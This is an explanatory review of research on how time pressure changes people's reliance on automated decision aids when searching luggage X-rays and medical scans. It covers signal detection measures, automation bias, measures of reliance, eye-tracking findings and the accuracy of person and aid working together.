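# Time pressure and reliance on automated decision aids: evidence from medical visual search and luggage screening

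## What does a person do when searching an image with an automated aid?

An automated decision aid is software that examines the same case as a person and recommends an answer, but leaves the decision to the person. Airport screeners use aids to look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of luggage, and doctors use them to look for disease in scans and tissue samples. Both search for a target, such as a knife or a lesion, often under time pressure, meaning a limit on viewing or deciding that is short enough to change how a person works. Psychologists' experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on the aid and search less themselves. The disagreement is partly about what happens during a single aided search, and partly about how a researcher can tell whether a person's answer came from the aid or from the image.

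### One bag, five or ten seconds

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) describes a laboratory version of the screener's task. First, a filled circle appears on the participant's screen for half a second. Red means the aid has classed the next bag as a threat, and green means it has not. A fixation cross follows for a second and a half. Then the whole X-ray image appears for a fifth of a second, and a countdown starts above it, from 5 seconds for people in the high-pressure group and from 10 for the rest. A frame in the colour of the advice surrounds the image, and a label repeats the advice ("no threat" or "threat item"), so participants don't have to remember it.

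After the flash, the image of the bag turns grey. The participant uses the mouse to move a small window across it, revealing only about a sixteenth of the picture at a time. Each area turns grey again when the window moves on. The participant ends the search by pressing a key for "present" or "absent". If the countdown runs out first, the trial counts as "absent" and the bag is let through.

Half the bags held a gun or a knife. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 85% of the time. Rieger and colleagues deliberately set the aid to make more false alarms than misses, because designers of safety-critical systems would usually rather stop a harmless bag than pass a dangerous one. They told participants that the aid could err in both directions and let them decide whether to follow it.

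Answering "present" and answering "absent" take different amounts of work. On a common model of visual search, people inspect one item after another and stop as soon as they find a target. If they haven't found one, they have to decide when they have searched enough of the bag to answer "absent". A short countdown forces them to decide early. A green circle can do the same, since it gives them a reason to stop. A red circle helps less than it may seem to, because it doesn't show where in the bag the weapon is.

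A medical search broadly resembles a luggage search. A doctor looks through a cluttered image for something that may not be there, with advice on the screen and other cases waiting. But some differences affect how the experiments should be read. A lesion may be only a slight change of texture, without the known shape of a gun. One gun is enough to decide about a bag, but a scan can hold several findings, and a doctor who stops at the first may miss the next. The pressure in a clinic usually comes from workload rather than a countdown. Some medical questions also have no yes-or-no answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts had to estimate what percentage of the cells in a patch of tissue were tumour cells, so both their answers and the aid's influence have to be scored differently.

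Aids also differ in how much they tell the person about the target. The circle in the luggage experiment applied to the whole image. *Benefits of decision support systems in relation to task difficulty* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes explosives detection systems for cabin baggage, introduced in several countries, that highlight the areas of the X-ray image that could contain explosive material. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that cues in airports and in medicine may concern the presence of a target, its location or both. When an aid labels a whole image a threat, the person still has to find the knife, and if they can't, they must decide whether the aid is wrong or they haven't looked hard enough. A highlighted area takes only a moment to check, but the mark may be in the wrong place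 and draw attention away from the target. The way advice is expressed varies too. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a plain alarm, an alarm graded by likelihood and an automated decision in a simulated subway checkpoint.

### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

A yes-or-no search can end in four ways, which the teaching notes *Signal Detection Theory Handout* illustrate with a radiologist looking for a tumour in a CT scan. If there is a tumour, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there is none, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of target-present images that the person calls "present", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of target-absent images that the person calls "present". The miss rate is 1 − H.

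Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate alone measures how well someone can tell targets from harmless items. A screener who stops every bag, for example, has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, therefore separates the viewer's sensitivity from their response criterion. The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target. Images with a target give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap because a harmless tool can look like a knife and a knife seen edge-on can be hard to recognize. The viewer answers "present" when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two ranges. Lowering the criterion catches more knives but also stops more harmless bags, so raising the hit rate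 while lowering the false-alarm rate requires better sensitivity.

The usual measures of the two are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two sorts of image apart, and larger values mean better discrimination. A C of 0 means no leaning either way. Negative values mean a leaning towards "present" (researchers call this a liberal criterion), positive values a leaning towards "absent" (a conservative one).

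A hypothetical screener inspects 100 bags with a knife and 100 without. She catches 90 of the knives and stops 20 of the harmless bags, so H = 0.90 and F = 0.20. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and −0.84. Her sensitivity is d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and her criterion is C = −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22, which means she leans slightly towards answering "present". On a busy afternoon, she catches only 80 knives. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

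| Invented case | Knives caught | Harmless bags stopped | d′ | C | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% |
| Busy afternoon, more caution about stopping bags | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.12 | +0.22 | 85% |
| Busy afternoon, poorer discrimination | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% |

On the cautious afternoon, the screener distinguishes bags with knives from bags without them as well as before, but her criterion is stricter, so she needs more evidence before she stops a bag. She misses twice as many knives, although her percentage of correct answers is unchanged. In the last row, she is worse at telling the bags apart, and her criterion has also shifted.

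A changed criterion and reduced sensitivity need different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a changed criterion. Remedies designed for that cause would fail if the problem were sensitivity. They also report that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

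The same calculations apply to the aid. Rieger and colleagues report a C of −0.564 for their aid, a marked bias towards "present" that fits its eight false alarms for every miss. Aid-alone performance is the score the aid would get if people always followed its advice, and it is a natural benchmark for the person and the aid together.

d′ changes with the criterion unless both ranges of evidence follow the normal curve and are equally wide, and researchers cannot tell from yes-or-no answers whether these conditions hold. Some luggage studies, including Rieger and colleagues', therefore report d_a, a measure related to d′ that allows for unequal widths. The formula for d′ also fails for perfect scores, since z(1) is infinite. A common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total number of trials. Thirty hits out of thirty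 then become 30.5 out of 31, or 0.984, which has a finite z.

### Reliance, compliance and automation bias

Sensitivity and criterion describe a person's answers but not how the person reached them. A screener who presses "absent" after the aid shows a green circle may have searched the whole bag or none of it. Reliance, in the broad sense, means letting the aid's advice replace or outweigh one's own inspection. Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong.

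Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "reliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning system's alarm, from reliance, which is not acting as long as the system gives no alarm. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had already suggested this distinction. Its student participants also kept responding to warnings until the end of the experiment even when the warnings had no validity, so people do not simply learn to ignore bad advice.

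Reliance and compliance show up differently in eye movements. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for objects and monitor a set of gauges. Some had an alert that sounded when a gauge went wrong. Pilots without an alert spent 13% of their viewing time on the gauges. With a perfect alert, the figure fell to 5.7%. This is reliance in the narrow sense, because pilots took the alert's silence to mean that the gauges were fine. With an alert that was right 60% of the time and erred mostly by missing failures, the figure rose to 18.6%, higher than with no alert. Compliance showed in how fast pilots looked at the gauges once the alert sounded. They took about 4 seconds with the perfect and the miss-prone alerts, but 16 seconds with an equally unreliable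 alert that erred mostly by raising false alarms. Misses therefore reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced compliance and, to some extent, reliance too, since pilots kept glancing at the gauges when the alert was silent. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In the luggage task, a screener complies by answering "present" because the circle is red, and relies on the aid in the narrow sense by ending the search because the circle is green. Reliance in the broad sense covers both behaviors. A researcher can measure each behavior by computing the response criterion, C, separately for bags with a red circle and bags with a green circle, then comparing each value with the same person's C on unaided bags. Compliance lowers C after a red circle, and narrow reliance raises it after a green one.

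Automation bias refers to errors that people make because they use an aid's output instead of checking the evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, divides them into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka's group tested both with 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. On six occasions the aid failed to prompt a needed response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed all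 six, although they knew that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not. Over the whole session, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89 of 100, compared with 84 for the others.

These students also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, whereas a screener with one bag on the screen has one task and one deadline. The difference matters because the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a lack of vigilance towards a machine that seems to work, occurs when several tasks compete for attention.

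Skitka's two categories, omission and commission errors, also fit luggage screening imperfectly. Accepting a false "threat" label is plainly a commission error. But researchers can reasonably classify a missed knife under a green "no threat" label as an omission error, because the aid failed to detect the weapon, or as a commission error, because the screener followed an explicit recommendation.

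People can accept an automated aid's wrong answer for different reasons. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three in their work on a simulated life-support system. Some people do not gather the information that would expose the aid's mistake, some gather it but decide to believe the aid anyway, and some look at it without taking it in. Earlier studies with the same kind of task pointed mostly to the first reason, because few people who had checked everything necessary accepted a false diagnosis.

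### How to tell whether someone relied on the aid

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. It is a poor measure because a person and an aid that are both accurate will often agree even if the person ignores the aid. If a screener is right on 180 of 200 bags, an aid is right on 170, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 153 bags and both wrong on 3. They will therefore agree on 156 bags, or 78%, even if the screener never looks at the advice. Agreement will be higher still if the same bags are hard for both.

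Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the advice, because when the two agree there is no choice between them to measure. Their reliance level is the probability that the person ends up with the aid's answer in those cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, likewise object that agreement with the aid reveals little about how the advice influenced people. Questionnaires about trust are no substitute for measuring reliance, since a person may distrust an aid and still have to use it.

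Changed answers measure reliance more closely than agreement does. The experimenter records a first answer, shows the advice and records a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times the person switched to the aid's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. The invented screener initially disagreed with her aid on 44 bags. If she switches on 22 of them, her switch fraction is 50%, while her agreement fraction rises only from 78% to 89%. Whether switching helps depends on which bags she switches on, since she was right on 27 of the 44 and the aid was right on the other 17.

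The method needs a first answer, which can be collected with the multi-step procedures used in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The luggage trial described above cannot provide one, because the red or green circle appears before the bag. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, put the advice after the inspection in one of their two luggage experiments, but that order guarantees that people search for themselves first, which is the behaviour in question. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing aided and unaided groups. Suppose that 40% of unaided people call a certain bag harmless and the aid labels it a threat. If only 10% of aided people call it harmless, the difference is 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. Because the estimate describes groups, it cannot identify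 which individuals accepted the advice. It is also somewhat arbitrary, because *Beyond AI advice* enters a rate of zero wherever the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the aid, and this lowers the average with cases that contain no information about acceptance.

Agreement with wrong advice is the most direct sign of overreliance, provided that there is a baseline. A screener who misses a knife after the aid marks the bag as clear might have missed it anyway, so only the extra misses, compared with the same images unaided, can be attributed to the aid. If people give an answer before seeing the advice, a researcher can count the correct judgements that became wrong after bad advice. Medical studies call these negative consultations, and Rosbach and colleagues use them as their measure of automation bias. Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by hindsight, because a person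 who knows that the aid is usually better than she is acts sensibly in following it, even in a case where it happens to be wrong. They therefore say that a person over-relies only if she follows the aid more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would. That standard is fairer, but it requires knowing how well the person performs without the aid.

For estimates on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

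weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the aid gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk in which the average weight was about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the advice is as good as the person's own judgement and independent of it.

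The weight of advice formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small shifts can produce large weights. For example, a pathologist who goes from 58% to 62% after advice of 60% gets a weight of 2. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight. Many researchers clip such values to lie between 0 and 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Another version divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 30% has a weight of −0.5 with the first formula but 0.25 with the second, as if she had followed the aid a little.

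All these measures are based on participants' answers. Search amount instead measures the inspection itself, as the share of an image that a person inspects before deciding. The luggage experiment uses a moving window to measure this. The computer records how much of the bag each participant uncovered, which distinguishes an "absent" answer given after a full search from one given after a glance. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use eye tracking for the same purpose in a drone-monitoring task, arguing that outcomes alone can fail to show whether users verified the advice.

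A small amount of searching indicates reliance only if people search less with the aid than without it at the same time limit, because a countdown shortens the search either way. The percentage of the image searched means little on its own, because bags do not fill the whole picture and nobody needs to search the empty margin. The window also removes the peripheral vision that a real screener would use. Even a person who searches the whole image may be relying on the aid. Manzey and colleagues describe people looking at the evidence without taking it in, and someone in that state can uncover the knife and still press "absent".

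## Why does time pressure make unaided search worse?

A screener can miss a knife because she never looked at it, or because she looked at it and didn't recognise it. Hurrying could cause either mistake. An eye-tracking experiment with luggage X-rays suggests that hurrying mostly keeps people from looking in the right place. Results from other search tasks are less clear, and the evidence from radiologists is limited.

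### Speed, accuracy and evidence

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews evidence of it in people, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, sorted their answers by the time taken, and found that accuracy varied systematically with time.

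Most current models explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by assuming that the brain takes in evidence as a series of noisy samples and answers when the total for one option reaches a threshold. A lower threshold produces faster answers but leaves less time for the noise to average out, so a few misleading samples can be enough to trigger a wrong answer.

Suppose that a screener is wondering whether a dark bar in a bag is a blade, and that each sample points to the right answer with probability p = 0.7. She answers when one option is ahead by k samples. Her chance of being right is then

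pᵏ ÷ [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

If she answers at a lead of one, she needs only one sample and is right 70% of the time. Waiting for a lead of two takes about 3.4 samples on average and raises her accuracy to 84%. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 6.4 and raises it to 93%. Each extra point of accuracy takes more time than the last, so a mild deadline may reduce accuracy only a little, while a severe one reduces it a lot.

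Very short deadlines can also make people guess. According to an early theory that Heitz describes, hurried people either guess blindly or answer carefully. When the psychologist Swensson had people judge which of two rectangles was longer, the theory fitted the easy comparisons. On harder ones, accuracy still varied with time after Swensson excluded the likely guesses, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

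### Where a deadline cuts the search short

A bag holds many objects, so a screener must do more than judge one dark bar. Psychologists call the item-by-item model of search self-terminating because the searcher stops after finding a target. Rieger and colleagues use this model to predict that time pressure will mainly shorten searches of images without a target.

The prediction follows from counting the objects a screener has to inspect. A screener who inspects four objects a second, in random order and without repeats, needs 5 seconds to go through all 20 objects in a harmless bag. If one of the 20 is a knife, she reaches it after 10.5 objects on average, or about 2.6 seconds.

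If she has only 3 seconds, she can check 12 objects. Every search of a harmless bag then takes 3 seconds instead of 5. When a bag contains a knife, she reaches it within the first 12 objects 60% of the time. The deadline shortens only the other 40% of these searches, in which she runs out of time, so her average search of a bag with a knife falls only from 2.6 to about 2.2 seconds.

The errors fall on the bags that contain a knife. If the screener answers "absent" whenever she has found nothing, she is still right about every harmless bag, however little of it she saw. But she misses the 40% of knives that lay among the eight objects she didn't reach. With n objects and time to check k of them, the deadline alone produces a miss rate of 1 − k/n. As predicted, Rieger and colleagues found that a shorter countdown reduced search mainly on bags without a weapon.

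Searchers don't inspect everything even when they have plenty of time. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of visual search, treats stopping as a choice in which people weigh the time saved against the risk of missing the target. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, describe the most detailed account of how people make this choice, a model by Chun and Wolfe. In that model, people first look rapidly at the whole image and rank the objects by how much they resemble the target. They then inspect the objects in that order and stop at a quitting threshold, below which nothing seems worth checking. They search further down the ranking after missing a target and slightly less far after correctly answering "absent".

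If Chun and Wolfe are right, a deadline should usually reduce detection by less than the 40% in the example, because the objects left unchecked are the ones that look least like a knife. The reduction should be largest when the knife itself doesn't look like one at first glance, such as when it is seen edge-on.

The model works only if people learn about their misses, which screeners and radiologists rarely do. Becker and colleagues therefore tested whether people judge when to quit from how long it usually takes to find a target. They had 38 students search screens of 24 tiny letter Cs for one with its gap at the top. On trials with a target, the screen at first contained none. The experimenters used an eye tracker to add one near where the student was about to look, after 2 seconds in one block of trials and 4 seconds in the other. On screens without a target, students gave up about 0.65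 seconds sooner in the 2-second block than in the 4-second block, although the screens were no easier. A spell of hurried work might therefore teach people to quit early even after the pressure has gone, because the targets that a hurried person finds are all ones that turned up quickly, but Becker and colleagues did not test this.

### Looking at the target and recognising it

Detecting a target usually takes two steps. The searcher's eyes have to reach it, and the searcher has to recognise it. If coverage is the share of targets that the eyes reach, and recognition is the share of those that the person then identifies, then

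hit rate ≈ coverage × recognition

A hypothetical screener working at her own pace looks at 90 of 100 knives and recognises nine in ten of them, so she catches 81. She also stops 9 of 100 harmless bags because something in them looked like a knife. When she hurries, she looks at only 70 of the knives and still recognises nine in ten, so she catches 63. She also looks at fewer harmless objects, so her false alarms drop in proportion, from 9 to 7.

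In signal detection terms, her sensitivity, d′, falls from 2.22 to 1.81, and her response criterion, C, rises from +0.23 to +0.57. The whole change comes from the objects she never reached, since she demands exactly as much evidence as before from each object she looks at. A researcher who had only these two figures could wrongly conclude that she had become more reluctant to call anything a knife. Her hit rate doesn't reveal the cause either, because she would also have caught 63 knives if she had still looked at 90 but recognised only 70% of them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know where she looked.

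McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, measured both steps in 2004 with 16 young adults who searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives. The participants had no deadline, though McCarley and colleagues asked them not to take longer than they needed. In the first session their eyes landed on or near the knife in 69% of the bags that had one, and they then detected it 77% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a hit rate of only 53%, but the actual figure was 71%. The gap arose because people also detected 54% of the knives that they never looked at directly, presumably from the corner of the eye. A fuller formula has to add these:

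hit rate = coverage × recognition + (1 − coverage) × detection without a direct look

With the 2004 figures, this comes to 0.53 + 0.17 = 0.70, close to what McCarley and colleagues observed.

For small targets, the hit rate is roughly the share of targets that the searcher looks near, multiplied by the share of those that the searcher recognises. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, 13 radiologists looked for artificial nodules 5 millimetres across in 40 CT scans of the lungs while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Of the 992 nodules they detected correctly, 990 lay within about 3 centimetres of a point they had looked at. They spent a little over three minutes on a scan, and on average their gaze came within that distance of only 27% of the lung tissue. The least successful reader looked near 100 of the 157 nodules (64%) and identified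 47 of those (47%), for a hit rate of 30%. The best reader found 114. Radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.62).

Recognition therefore matters a great deal even without a deadline. On ordinary chest X-rays it may matter more than coverage, because *Detection or decision errors?*, a study of missed early lung cancers, reports that radiologists' eyes had landed on most of the nodules. A flat chest image takes less searching than a stack of CT slices, so a deadline has less room to reduce coverage, and a hurried reader may make different kinds of mistakes than on CT.

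### Eye movements under time pressure

The most direct test with luggage is McCarley's 2009 experiment, in which observers searched simulated baggage X-rays under instructions to emphasise either speed or accuracy while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When they emphasised speed, they made fewer and briefer fixations, the pauses during which the eyes take in detail. Their eyes also jumped further between fixations, so they sampled the bag more sparsely. They were less accurate because their eyes more often failed to land on the target and because they noticed fewer of the targets they had not looked at directly. Once their eyes landed on a target, they detected it about equally often under both instructions.

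In the fuller formula, hurrying lowered coverage and the detection of targets people hadn't looked at directly, but it left recognition almost unchanged. This is a little surprising, because shorter fixations should provide less evidence. One possible explanation is that most fixations fall on harmless objects, so a hurried person can save time on those and still look longer at anything that resembles a weapon.

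In the 2004 experiment, four sessions of practice raised recognition from 77% to 89% but did not make people any more likely to look at the knife. If time pressure mainly makes people look at less of the image, this kind of practice would not correct that.

El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, found a different pattern. Students searched for a named object among 24 in a virtual living room, shown through a headset with a built-in eye tracker. The room was wide enough that they had to turn their heads. Half of the blocks had no time limit, and in the other half the search ended after 3 seconds. El Iskandarani and Riggs chose this limit because six people in a pilot study had needed about 2 seconds on average.

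El Iskandarani and Riggs analysed data from 39 students and found that the time limit lowered accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, from about 93%. To see how the search had changed, they compared only successful searches that took less than 3 seconds in both conditions. In these searches, the students were no faster overall under the limit, and they looked at about as many objects. They took 66 milliseconds longer to look at the target, but then needed 83 milliseconds less to confirm it. They also spent about 25 milliseconds less on each object along the way.

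El Iskandarani and Riggs conclude that the limit mainly prevented people from finishing difficult searches. Someone who began on the wrong side of the room had no time to turn back. This is also a loss of coverage, but it happened because the students ran out of time, not because they chose to search less. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the scoring, since a search that took 4 seconds counted as a success without the limit and as a failure with it.

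The living-room task also leaves out much of what a screener does. Every room contained the target, so participants never had to decide when to give up, and the study could not compare these searches with target-absent ones. The eye-movement analysis covered only successful searches, so it cannot show whether the quicker confirmation led people to overlook targets they had looked at.

How researchers apply time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. El Iskandarani and Riggs distinguish instructions to be quick, which McCarley used, from explicit time limits. Some researchers set one limit for everybody, as Rieger and colleagues did within each of their groups, and others base each person's limit on their speed in an untimed session. A shared limit puts more pressure on slow searchers than on fast ones. People told to be quick can still spend longer on a difficult bag, but a time limit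 cuts short searches of difficult bags first.

The type of image probably also matters. El Iskandarani and Riggs cite a letter-display experiment by Cambronero-Delgadillo and colleagues in which time pressure had no significant effect on the number or length of fixations. Results like this suggest that hurried people sometimes spend less time deciding without changing how they scan.

Rewards may recover some of the accuracy lost to time pressure. Under the time limit, the students in the virtual room were 6 or 7 percentage points more accurate on trials where they could earn points towards cash prizes than on trials where they could not. Without the limit, the points made no significant difference, perhaps because accuracy was already high. El Iskandarani and Riggs caution that rewards in safety-critical work could encourage people to work faster but less carefully.

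### Radiologists reading faster than usual

Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* (2015) reports the clearest evidence from medicine, a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues. They first measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at that speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice the speed. The five made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed.

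The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.032), but the test treated the 120 readings as independent even though they came from only five people. Four of the five missed more at the higher speed. That is a reason to take the effect seriously, but results from five people give little indication of how large it is among radiologists in general.

How well people search in a short time depends on how obvious the target is. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious cancers and 40 healthy people, for viewing times that started at a quarter of a second. According to Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, a very brief look was largely enough for the obvious lesions, but the observers missed a substantial portion of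 the subtle ones even with unlimited time.

Whitaker and Cox's own experiment points in the opposite direction from the CT study. They gave 21 final-year radiography students 30 X-rays of limbs and pelvises, half of them abnormal. Seven students had 15 seconds per image, seven had 30 seconds and seven had no limit. Average accuracy was 83% with 15 seconds, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with no limit. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the slowest student in the unlimited group was also the least accurate, which could have noticeably lowered the average of a group of seven. Fifteen seconds may also have been long enough to spot a simple fracture, so the limit may not have put the students under real time pressure.

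The 15-second group wrongly called about 14% of normal findings abnormal, compared with 27% in the unlimited group. Whitaker and Cox suggest that students with more time dwelt on doubtful areas and persuaded themselves that they saw an abnormality. They also cite an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, in which 14 radiologists read 90 images at three different speeds and made fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of those radiologists could work in half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept it up. Hurried readers may examine less of each image, which would lead them to miss more abnormalities but also to mistake fewer harmless shadows for abnormalities.

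According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin warn that many papers on reading speed use only a few radiologists and a limited number of images. They say such samples may be acceptable in a pilot study but are too small to support conclusions about the whole profession.

### A deadline for each image or a long queue

Radiologists with a list of cases to finish can decide how to divide their time. They can hurry through the easy scans to leave more time for a hard one or, as Applied Radiology mentions, put a complex case aside until they are less tired. A fixed time limit per image prevents both. But a long list also brings fatigue and interruptions that a laboratory countdown doesn't reproduce.

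In *Context matters*, Clark, Cain and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of organising the same search task. In one version, people had a fixed amount of searching to complete, as in radiology, and in the other they searched for a fixed length of time, as in airport security. People with a fixed amount to complete made more errors on images that contained more than one target. A likely reason is that they could finish sooner by moving on, while people working for a fixed time could not. If so, a queue can make people hurry even without a deadline.

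Hospital records show more errors on busier shifts. Radiology Business describes a study by Ivanovic and colleagues of 643 errors by neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine. The error rate was 1.59 per 1,000 examinations on shifts with 26 or fewer CT and MR examinations, and 2.58 on busier shifts. This is an increase of about 60%, but it amounts to about one additional recorded error per 1,000 examinations. These figures cannot show how much of the increase was due to haste.

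Comparing reading times across different scans can hide or even reverse the effect of hurrying, because difficult scans take longer and also produce more mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a comparison of 564 examinations with errors and a control group, which linked errors to busier shifts but also to longer reading times. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a smaller comparison that found almost no difference, with an average of 25.8 minutes for 27 CT reports with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes for the control reports. Neither result means that slow reading is harmful or that haste is safe. Only an experiment that changes the time available for comparable scans avoids this problem, and the largest effect from such an experiment in this report is based on five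 radiologists.

*Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on reading speed and errors, and concludes that this research cannot yet support legal limits on radiologists' workloads. It adds that limits without a scientific basis might do more harm than having none.

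## When would a hurried person do better by following the aid?

Hurrying makes a person less accurate, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of an aid that has finished its analysis before the image appears. The less time a person has, the more they can gain from following a good aid. Yet people often underuse good aids even without time pressure.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed 113 adults squares of random blue and orange dots and asked which colour had more dots. The dots stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In half of the test trials, an aid gave its answer just before the dots appeared. Bartlett and McCarley told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and told them after each answer whether it was correct. Participants were right on about 84% of the pictures alone and about 90% with the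 aid. They would have scored 93% by copying the aid without looking at the dots. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, also found that people using an aid to compare photographs of faces scored lower on average than the aid itself.

### Simulated drone images

If people with plenty of time overrule a good aid too often, a deadline might improve their performance by discouraging them from overruling it. Rice and co-authors tested this in a series of experiments, including work reported in the conference paper *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid that recommended an answer. They varied the aid's reliability and how much time people had to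 evaluate its recommendations.

People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This extra dependence improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid's reliability was low.

In 2009, Rice and Keller also compared people's scores with the aid's score on its own. According to Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and scored below it. Hurried people tended to follow the recommendations and equalled or exceeded the aid's score.

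Rice and Keller's explanation, as summarised by McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, is that rushed people switch from deliberate to intuitive decisions. McGuire and Bernkopf asked whether the stress of hurrying could cause this switch even when people had enough time. They put about half of their 80 participants, most of them on active military duty, through a standard stress-inducing procedure. All the participants then predicted the next number in a sequence, with advice from one aid that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 60% of the time. Stress did not significantly change how often people replaced their first answer with the aid's. It lowered reliance on the better aid among men who did not know that correct answers earned money, but this subgroup was small. Stress alone therefore seems unlikely to explain Rice's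 results, although predicting numbers is a very different task from searching an image.

### What overruling the aid costs

Whether extra reliance helps depends on how often the aid is right and on which advice people stop overruling. In a task with only two answers, a person who overrules wrong advice is always right, and a person who overrules correct advice is always wrong. So

team accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

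where a is the aid's accuracy, c is the share of correct advice that the person overrules, and w is the share of wrong advice that the person overrules. Someone who always follows the aid has a c and a w of zero, and scores a.

In an invented example, people with ample time overrule 10% of an aid's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Time pressure cuts these shares to 3% and 30%. It therefore raises the combined accuracy of person and aid from 88.5% to 93.7% if the aid is right 95% of the time, but lowers it from 79.5% to 73.6% if the aid is right 65% of the time.

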